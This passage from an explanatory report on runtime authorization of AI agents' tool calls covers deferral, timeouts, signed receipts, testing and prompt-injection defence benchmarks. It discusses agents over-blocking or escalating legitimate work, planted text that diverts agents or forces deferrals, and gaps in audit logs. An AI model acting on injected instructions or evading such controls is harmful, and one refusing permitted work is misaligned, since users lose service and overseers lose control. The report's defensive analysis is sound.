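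He counts a later call as dependent only if it needs a value that the deferred call would return. That definition misses the lamp refund, where call 2 uses nothing that call 1 returns but relies on call 1 having changed the account. If the refund ran first, the money would go to the old account, which the customer may have closed. The shop can catch this kind of dependence by listing the records that each tool reads or changes. Both calls involve customer 118's payout account, so the system should keep them in order.

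If the customer owns the account, the system evaluates and runs calls 1, 2 and 4 in turn. Errico does not specify what should happen to the dependent calls if the check fails. Releasing the refund would send the money to the old account, so it is safer to deny calls 2 and 4 and let the agent ask the customer where the refund should go. The refund's time limit should also start only when the payout change is settled. Otherwise, a refund with a one-hour limit would expire long before the ownership check finished.

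Three calls from this session are now on hold. If that is the shop's limit, the system should deny the next call that it would otherwise defer. Errico's broader rule is to "deny subsequent actions" once a session exceeds its limit. Taken literally, this would block another parcel search, even though the search would not add to the queue.

Calls can also wait for each other. Some services verify a bank account by sending it a few cents. If the shop's system made that test payment wait for the payout change, neither could finish, because the change needs the payment to verify the account. Before starting a required wait, *AutoSwarm* checks that the respondent can answer without the waiting task's result. The shop could run the same check when it writes the rule, and exempt the test payment.

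### Whether the answer is worth waiting for

The earlier cost rule left out deferral. Once the shop knows how accurate the check is, it can use the formula for step-up, with the check's error rates in place of the approver's and the cost of delay, d, in place of the cost of review:

Defer: (1 − p)(1 − f)B − pmL − d

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier example, a good call brings a benefit of $50 and a harmful one causes a loss of $5,000. The careful approver's figures are also unchanged. Two percent of payout changes are fraudulent. The ownership check misses 5 percent of harmful calls and stops 2 percent of good ones, and the delay costs $1.

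| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 5,000 | −$51.00 |
| Deny | No benefit and no loss | $0 |
| Step-up | 0.98 × 0.95 × 50 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 5,000 − 4 | $22.55 |
| Defer | 0.98 × 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 5,000 − 1 | $42.02 |

Deferral is worth $19.47 more than step-up, and $15 of that comes from missing fewer fraudulent changes. It remains the better choice until the delay costs about $20.47. If each day of waiting cost $1, the shop could wait about 20 days.

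This calculation assumes that the result always arrives. If it arrives before the deadline with probability r, and the system denies the call otherwise, deferral is worth 43.02r − 1, which beats step-up only if r is above about 55 percent. If the system instead sends the call to the careful approver when the result doesn't arrive in time, deferral beats step-up if r is above about 5 percent.

That comparison makes escalation after a timeout look much better than denial, but it assumes that unanswered calls are no riskier than the rest. Fraudsters may be more likely to give account details that a bank cannot verify. If 5 percent of the unanswered changes were fraudulent, the risk would exceed the careful approver's upper cutoff of 4.15 percent, and the shop should deny them.

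Waiting is also a poor choice when mistakes are cheap to fix. If the shop could undo a wrong change for $20, allowing the call would be worth $48.60 and deferring it $47.00. Bhadane and colleagues still require the missing evidence for reversible actions as well as irreversible ones. That makes sense when a law or contract requires the evidence, but for an ordinary reversible change the shop may do better to proceed and correct the occasional error.

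### When the fact never arrives

AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts as a common mistake, because an agent can stall indefinitely when nobody answers. An agent can also stall while waiting for a verification service, which can fail, lose a request or go out of business.

Formal guarantees may not prevent indefinite deferral. Fatmi guarantees that every action eventually receives a decision but counts "defer" as a decision, so a system could meet the guarantee while leaving a payout change on hold forever. Fatmi lists the expiry of a timeout among the ways to resolve a deferral, which means an operator has to set a timeout.

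Errico's AARM is stricter. It requires a configurable time limit, makes denial the default when the limit expires, and prohibits allowing the call because no answer arrived. Tallam has the system decide again at the deadline, often by pausing the agent or escalating the matter. For the payout change, denial is the better default because the customer can ask again and the old account still works. Escalation may be better for a call that cannot simply be repeated, such as a reply to a legal notice due that day.

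A timeout also has to leave the agent with accurate information. When a wait expires, *AutoSwarm* keeps the unanswered question and does not treat the missing result as accepted. Any further work takes the missing result into account, and the agent's superior can receive the original objective, the information requested and the evidence so far. The shop's agent should likewise tell the customer that the account has not changed, instead of writing the rest of its reply as though it had.

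### Authority that goes stale

The authority behind a deferred call may lapse before the call runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay and points out that expiry dates on tokens (the credentials software presents to a service) solve only part of the problem. A token can remain valid after its task is over, or it can expire halfway through, in which case a new token will not restore the reason for the original request.

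Suppose the customer writes an hour later that the old account is fine after all. The agent's token is still valid and the ownership check succeeds, so a system that checked only those two things would still change the account. The re-evaluation should therefore also confirm that the customer still wants the change.

Errico requires the system to preserve the identities behind a held call and to check that identity claims are fresh and that nobody has revoked them. The receipt should always show who made the request, but the system should check that person's current status just before the call runs, because an employee who asked for a change on Friday may have left the company by Monday.

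Storing the original token with the call would be risky because someone could steal the token or it could expire. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the component that carries out actions holds the credentials, so the agent never needs a token for the payout system. If that component requests a short-lived credential only after the ownership check succeeds, the length of the wait no longer matters.

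*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that repeated checks add to approval fatigue when they involve people. The shop can avoid this by running automated checks every time, such as whether an account is still active, and asking the customer again only if something relevant has changed.

### One change, however many requests

An agent that receives no response for an hour may submit the payout change again. The system should attach the new request to the existing record, so that one result applies to both. Fatmi tested this situation with the 500 concurrent requests described earlier.

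The test used requests that were waiting for a person's approval, so it did not cover deferral when a fact is late or inconclusive. The system also ran as a single process on one machine, with no reported crash or restart during the wait. The test shows that duplicates can share a decision while the process is running, but not that the decision would survive for a day.

Duplicates can also arise after the wait, if the connection drops before the payout system confirms the change. An idempotency key helps only if the service at the other end uses it. Bhadane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of service by what happens to a repeat:

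| Service | What happens to a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Records the request and makes the change in one transaction | It changes nothing the second time |
| Accepts a change only with a current token | The service rejects the old token |
| Offers neither protection | The duplicate shows up later, when someone compares the records |

Repeating a payout change does little harm because the account ends up the same, but repeating the $300 lamp refund would cost the shop another $300. If its payment provider offered neither protection, the shop should check the payment's status before trying again, and send unclear cases to a person.

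### Keeping a held call through a restart

The simplest way to wait is to leave the agent's program running with a timer. This works for a check that takes seconds but is unsafe for one that takes a day. Statifier's *How to make a delayed send outlive the process*, a guide to a software library, explains that the library's built-in timers stop when the machine running them restarts or crashes, or when someone installs a new version. It advises developers to handle the scheduling themselves for timeouts of hours or days.

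If the timer for the payout change were lost, the call could stay on hold with no deadline. If the stored call were lost too, the change would never happen and nobody would know why. A durable design keeps the call, the fact it is waiting for and the deadline in a database, and starts a new process when the result arrives. Fatmi recommends this kind of stored record, identified by the action's hash, over a long-running workflow.

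Several existing products provide parts of this:

| Product | How the call waits | Who handles the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Step Functions, a workflow service | The workflow pauses until another program returns its task token | The workflow, if the developer sets a time limit |
| Bedrock Agents, with return of control | The application receives the call and decides when to continue | The application |
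| Bedrock AgentCore Runtime | A background task waits while the agent reports that it is busy | Usually a Step Functions workflow underneath |
| Claude Code, with a hook that returns `defer` | The turn ends, and another program resumes the session | The program that runs Claude Code |

Step Functions is the best fit for the payout change. The workflow issues a token and pauses until a program that receives the verification result returns the token and reports success or failure. AWS describes this method for human approval, but the answer doesn't have to come from a person. If the wait times out, the workflow can move to a step that denies the call or alerts the fraud team. The developer still has to add the second policy evaluation, because returning the token only resumes the workflow.

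On AgentCore, code that waits for an answer has to run in a separate thread or asynchronously. If it blocks the agent's health check, AWS ends the session after 15 minutes without a response.

### An attacker who creates the doubt

An attacker can do damage by filling the queue with deferred actions, even if none of the payout changes ever succeeds. Every trigger for deferral offers a way to do this. For example, the attacker can submit accounts at banks that respond slowly, or plant text that lowers the system's confidence by making an agent's next actions look unrelated to the user's request.

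The limit on held calls prevents a single session from filling the queue, but an attacker can exploit it. With a limit of three, planted text that causes three deferrals would make the system deny the next legitimate call that needed to wait. An attacker can also get around the limit by opening more sessions. If 200 sessions each had three calls on hold, and every call went to the fraud team after a timeout, the team would have 600 cases to review. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, and the team could easily miss a genuine fraud.

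Errico places denial of service against the authorization system outside AARM's scope and leaves it to ordinary measures such as spare capacity. Those measures help against a flood of traffic, but 600 calls are not many for a computer. The fraud team's time is scarcer, so the shop needs limits that apply to each customer across sessions. It could allow each customer one pending payout change and deny unanswered changes from new accounts without sending them to a person.

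Someone who has broken into a customer's account could exploit even that limit by submitting a change that will never clear, which would prevent the real customer from submitting one. The shop should let customers cancel a pending change after logging in again with a second factor, which the intruder may not have.

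## Testing the system and auditing its decisions

The shop can test its authorization system by submitting calls for which it knows the correct decision and checking what reaches the payment provider, the ledger and the customer database. It should use test copies of these, so that a failed test doesn't move real money. The agent's reply is not enough evidence, because a faulty system could report a denial after the refund had gone through.

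### Test cases

Errico gives a verification step for each of AARM's requirements. To test a denial, an assessor writes a rule, submits a call that matches it, and checks that the call does not run and that a receipt exists. The same method works for all five decisions:

| Decision | Input | Expected effect | Expected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | A $40 refund for a broken mug | The provider receives one $40 refund | Allow, with the outcome |
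| Deny | Deletion of one ledger entry | The ledger stays the same | Deny, with the rule and the reason |
| Modify | A customer export with seven columns | The database receives a query for three columns | Modify, with both versions of the call |
| Step-up | The $2,400 sofa refund | The provider receives nothing until the manager approves, then one refund | Step-up, with the manager's answer and the outcome |
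| Defer | A payout change while the ownership check is pending | The old account stays in place until the check succeeds, then changes once | Defer, with the reason, then a second receipt |

Every test that expects the system to stop a call needs a matching test that expects it to let a similar call run. Otherwise, a system that blocked everything would pass. For example, a tester who checks that the agent can't delete a ledger entry should also check that it can still look up an order.

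Four more tests cover faults and attacks:

| Fault | Input | Expected effect | Expected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No ownership result arrives before the deadline | The payout account stays the same | A second receipt with a denial |
| Changed parameters | The manager approves a refund to card 0004, and the agent submits it with card 9121 | Card 9121 receives nothing | A new held call with no approval |
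| Concurrent duplicates | 100 copies of the approved refund arrive together | The provider makes one payment | One execution, linked to every copy |
| Unavailable decision point | The tester stops the policy service and submits the $40 refund | The provider receives nothing | A failure record from the enforcement point |

The last test uses a call that the policy normally allows. A forbidden call might fail for another reason, so the test could miss a system that lets calls through when the policy service is down. In Fatmi's tests of timeouts and an emergency stop, the system denied or deferred all 200 calls.

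The shop should also test what happens when a fact changes after an approval. For instance, if someone corrects the warehouse record to "not received" before the refund runs, the system should hold the refund again.

The shop can check whether its tests detect mistakes by making one on purpose, such as removing the rule for large refunds. Millstone and colleagues inserted faults into their own system, and their tests detected all 23 that changed its behaviour. They also tested whether the order of the rules affected the result.

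### What a receipt contains and proves

Errico requires a signed receipt for every action. For the sofa refund, it might contain:

| Part | Required contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters and time | Refund $2,400 on order 5530 to card 0004 |
| Context | Session identifier and the context at the time of the decision | The customer's request and the agent's earlier lookups |
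| Identity | The person, service account and agent, with their roles and privileges | J. Ortiz, the refund service and the support agent |
| Decision | Result, matching policy and reason | Step-up, because the refund exceeds $500 |
| Approval, if any | Approver, answer and time | The refund manager approved it at 14:10 |
| Deferral, if any | Reason, and how and when it ended | None |
| Outcome | Result of the call and any error | The provider confirmed the payment |
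| Signature | A signature that anyone can check offline | An Ed25519 signature |

The system signs a receipt by converting it into a standard form and applying a private key. An auditor can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes an amount in the receipt from $2,400 to $240, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore proves that the record has not changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the decision was right. The $500 rule may be bad, the warehouse record may have been wrong, or the manager may have approved the refund without reading the screen. An attacker who controls the authorization system can also sign a false receipt, which is why Errico treats that system as critical infrastructure.

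Signing each receipt doesn't show whether any are missing either. A hash chain helps because each record contains a hash of the previous one, so a gap breaks the chain. Errico recommends a hash chain for the session context, but mentions chained storage of receipts only as a direction for research.

Tallam tested a hash chain by deleting one record at random from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2 percent of the deletions. It missed deletions of the last record, because no later record refers to it. Adding a separate attestation of the chain's latest hash raised detection to 100 percent. An attacker would choose which record to delete, though, and may well want to remove the most recent one. If the system attests the chain only once an hour, up to an hour of records could still disappear unnoticed.

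An auditor can also run the recorded call through the policy again. A different decision would suggest a fault or tampering. This check requires the exact policy and facts that the system used, but Errico's list includes the matching policy without its version. Fatmi's records include the version and a hash of the system's state. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the state is the right one, but the shop still has to keep that copy.

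Detailed receipts create a privacy problem because they copy parameters and session context. A receipt for an email could contain the whole message and customer data that the agent read earlier. Millstone and colleagues advise keeping audit records minimal and short-lived, but an investigator might need more than such records contain. The shop has to decide how long to keep receipts and who may read them.

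### Measuring performance

Receipts supply much of the data for measuring the system, but somebody has to judge which calls were harmful and which tasks were legitimate. These measures cover the main ways the system can fail:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions executed | Harmful calls that took effect, including those a person approved, as a share of harmful calls attempted |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks that reached the right result, as a share of those attempted |
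| Calls sent to people | Calls that a person had to decide, as a share of all calls |
| Wrongly changed requests | Modified calls that needed no change or received a bad one, as a share of modified calls |
| Time held | Median and 95th percentile time from hold to final decision |
| Expired deferrals | Deferrals that reached their deadline without an answer, as a share of deferrals |

Hold times should include calls that are still waiting. If the shop counts only finished calls, a few payout changes that have been stuck for a month will not affect the result.

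Per-call error rates can understate how often a system disrupts tasks. If the system wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate calls, about 33 percent of tasks that need 20 calls will have at least one call wrongly blocked (1 − 0.98²⁰). *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) therefore reports the share of harmless calls flagged and of harmless tasks flagged or blocked.

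Testers also need to know what stopped an attack. *PACE* (2026) separates policy interventions from refusals by the model, broken tools and ordinary task failures. Otherwise, an authorization system could get credit for stopping an attack that failed because the email server was down.

### A worked example with 1,000 calls

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the shop's calls with the decision each should have received, then compare the labels with what the system did. In this invented example, the rows give the right decision and the columns give the system's decision:

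| Right decision | Allow | Modify | Step-up | Defer | Deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 870 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 900 |
| Modify | 5 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Step-up | 2 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Defer | 1 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| Deny | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 879 | 41 | 44 | 19 | 17 | 1,000 |

The system made the right decision 95.1 percent of the time, only 5.1 points more than a system that allows everything would score. The individual cells are more useful. For example, nine of the 41 modified calls should not have been modified, and the other 32 still need checking in case the system made the wrong change.

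A rate also depends on its denominator. The system denied six of the 900 calls that should have run unchanged, which is 0.7 percent of those calls but 35 percent of all denials.

Now suppose a second system sends all 1,000 calls to a person. It never lets a harmful call run by itself, so it looks perfectly safe if the test stops at the system's decision:

| Measure | First system | Escalates everything |
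|---|---|---|
| Calls that should be denied but run without review | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Calls sent to a person | 44 | 1,000 |
| Review time, at two minutes each | 1 hour 28 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Calls that needed no control but were held or denied | 22 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Harmful calls that run if the approver misses 20 percent | 1.2 | 2 |
| Harmful calls that run if the approver misses 86.4 percent | About 1.9 | About 8.6 |

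In the last two rows, the harmful calls are the ten that should be denied, and the figures are averages. The higher miss rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Escalating everything is slower and also less safe, because the approver can accept calls that the first system would have denied.

Some benchmarks penalize unnecessary refusals and escalations. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against fraud, measures security on attacks and utility on matching legitimate requests. A legitimate request counts toward utility only if the agent completes it without an unnecessary refusal or escalation, so a system that escalated everything would have a utility score close to zero.

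*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses a coarser measure for guards that respond at several levels. It counts any response at levels 2 to 4 as an intervention, whether the call is a violation or harmless. A guard that always intervened would catch every violation but have a false-positive rate of 100 percent. The measure does not distinguish mild interventions from severe ones, so it would help little in choosing between step-up and deny.

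Tallam recommends a target range for the share of calls sent to people, since a very low share may mean that risky calls go unreviewed. The right range depends on the policy and the threats.

### Experiments on enforcement

Researchers have tested enforcement on tool calls mostly as a defence against prompt injection. Many use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. It measures how often an attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

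CaMeL separates the user's trusted instructions from untrusted data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it tracks where data came from and checks security policies at each tool call. Tallam reports that CaMeL completes 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Completion rates alone aren't enough to determine which kinds of decision caused the seven-point difference.

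*Progent* (2025) tested rules about which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them during the task. A separate solver checks whether each update would give the agent more freedom. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent lowered task completion on AgentDojo from 79.4 to 76.3 percent without an attack but raised it from 54.0 to 61.3 percent during attacks, probably because fewer attacks diverted the agent.

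Those results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, attack success fell to 0 percent. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so reviewing only those takes far fewer approvals than reviewing every update. But the person is approving a change in what the agent may do, unlike in a step-up, which covers one call. The 0 percent also depends on the reviewer removing inappropriate rules, and the studies of approval prompts suggest that many people would miss some.

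*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with Progent, using the same model for both and hand-written policies for Progent. Neither system let any attack succeed, so AgentDojo's attack success rate can't distinguish them. Progent's task completion rate during attacks was higher by a weighted average of 1.6 percentage points.

AgentDojo's original attacks have also become easier for models to resist. In *AutoDojo* (2026), they succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero but cut task completion from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. AutoDojo's generated attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time overall, more often than the original attacks had with no defence. A low success rate for the original attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

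Two other systems offer different sets of decisions. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), a runtime check either allows or blocks a call and attaches an explanation. *AgentSpec* (2025) has rules that can require a user's confirmation or make the agent re-examine its action. Its evaluation used three datasets.

| System | Beyond allow and deny |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | Not shown by the completion rate |
| Progent | Tested approval of changes to the rules, not of single calls |
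| Bounded Agents | Not shown by the comparison with Progent |
| ToolGuardian | No other runtime decisions |
| AgentSpec | Rules can require confirmation or self-examination |
| Millstone and colleagues | Tested changes to requests and results, and placing calls on hold |

### The closest test of a longer list of decisions

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The correct response was to leave the call unchanged in five tasks, change the request or its result in 54, defer it in two and deny it in ten. They counted a trial as a security failure if protected data reached the agent, its answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change took effect.

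Security failures occurred in 57.6 percent of trials when the prompt contained written rules but nothing enforced them, compared with 0.2 percent with enforcement. When related groups of tasks were given equal weight, the estimated reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

The share of tasks that a judge model rated as fulfilled fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent, partly because the scoring counted all denied and deferred tasks as unfulfilled, even when the system had responded correctly. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0 to 58.9 percent.

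The researchers also added the controls in stages, using one model:

| Controls | Trials without a security failure | Safe and useful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Block calls, narrow queries and filter records | 46.7% | 21.8% |
| Also remove fields from results | 69.4% | 37.6% |
| Also mask fields and limit what the agent can write | 88.6% | 51.9% |
| Also mask sensitive patterns in text | 100% | 63.0% |

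The experiment is good evidence that changing what passes between an agent and its tools can prevent leaks while preserving useful work. It does not compare this approach with a binary allow-or-deny system, because even the first stage could narrow queries. It also did not resume any held calls after approval, so it did not test step-up or deferral from start to finish. The researchers work for Redpanda, which has its own production version of the system, and they chose tasks in which the policy usually had to act.

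One trial also exposed a weakness in modifying results. The agent couldn't see a masked email address, but it could search by that field and read the number of matches. A search for "@partner" gave two matches, and searches for two names gave one each. Giving an agent the true row count so that it knows a list was shortened can therefore also reveal hidden data.

No published experiment appears to compare a binary system directly with a five-decision one. Tallam proposes comparing the Five-Plane design with ordinary policy engines, but they also differ in how they handle session history and delegation. A controlled test would give both systems the same tasks, facts and approvers. The binary system should also return reasons with its denials, so that the agent can try a smaller request. Otherwise, any advantage of the five-decision system might come only from its explanations.

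### AARM's conformance programme

A vendor can claim AARM conformance without any such experiment. On 30 April 2026, Errico counted 42 companies on the project's public list. Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal had "conformant" status. The others were "aligned", a label companies give themselves if their product addresses part of the problem. In August, Airia put the number of conformant platforms at fewer than ten.

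AARM's *Conformance Requirements* defines two levels of conformance. Core covers the six mandatory requirements, and Extended adds the three optional ones. A vendor completes a testing protocol, submits evidence for each requirement and receives a report within 14 days. Vendors must also have a production system with customers, take part in the AARM community, hold a recognized security certification such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001, and commit to continued benchmarking.

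Errico first interviewed the vendors himself. An AI agent now conducts the interviews, which take about an hour, and asks for a screenshot or document to support every "yes". The working group still reviews each submission and makes the final decision. Errico writes that the agent catches what human reviewers would catch, but he gives no error rates.

A screenshot can show that a rule exists or that the system blocked one call, but it is poor evidence that every call reaches the check or that 100 simultaneous copies of a refund request produce only one payment. The requirements also set no limit on how many harmful calls the system may execute or how many harmless calls it may block.

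The people involved in the programme have interests in it, although Errico calls conformant status "independently verified". He co-chairs the group that checks products against his own specification, and Vanta could gain compliance customers because the programme requires security certifications. Vendors gain a label that helps them sell, especially if buyers follow Errico's advice to require conformance. Some vendors also belong to the working group, so they may have a say in whether a competitor passes. Errico thanks Tallam as a contributor, so the Five-Plane design is less independent of AARM than it first appears.

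A recognized label saves buyers the work of evaluating each product. They can still ask a vendor to run the tests for changed parameters, duplicates and an unavailable decision point on the buyer's own tools.
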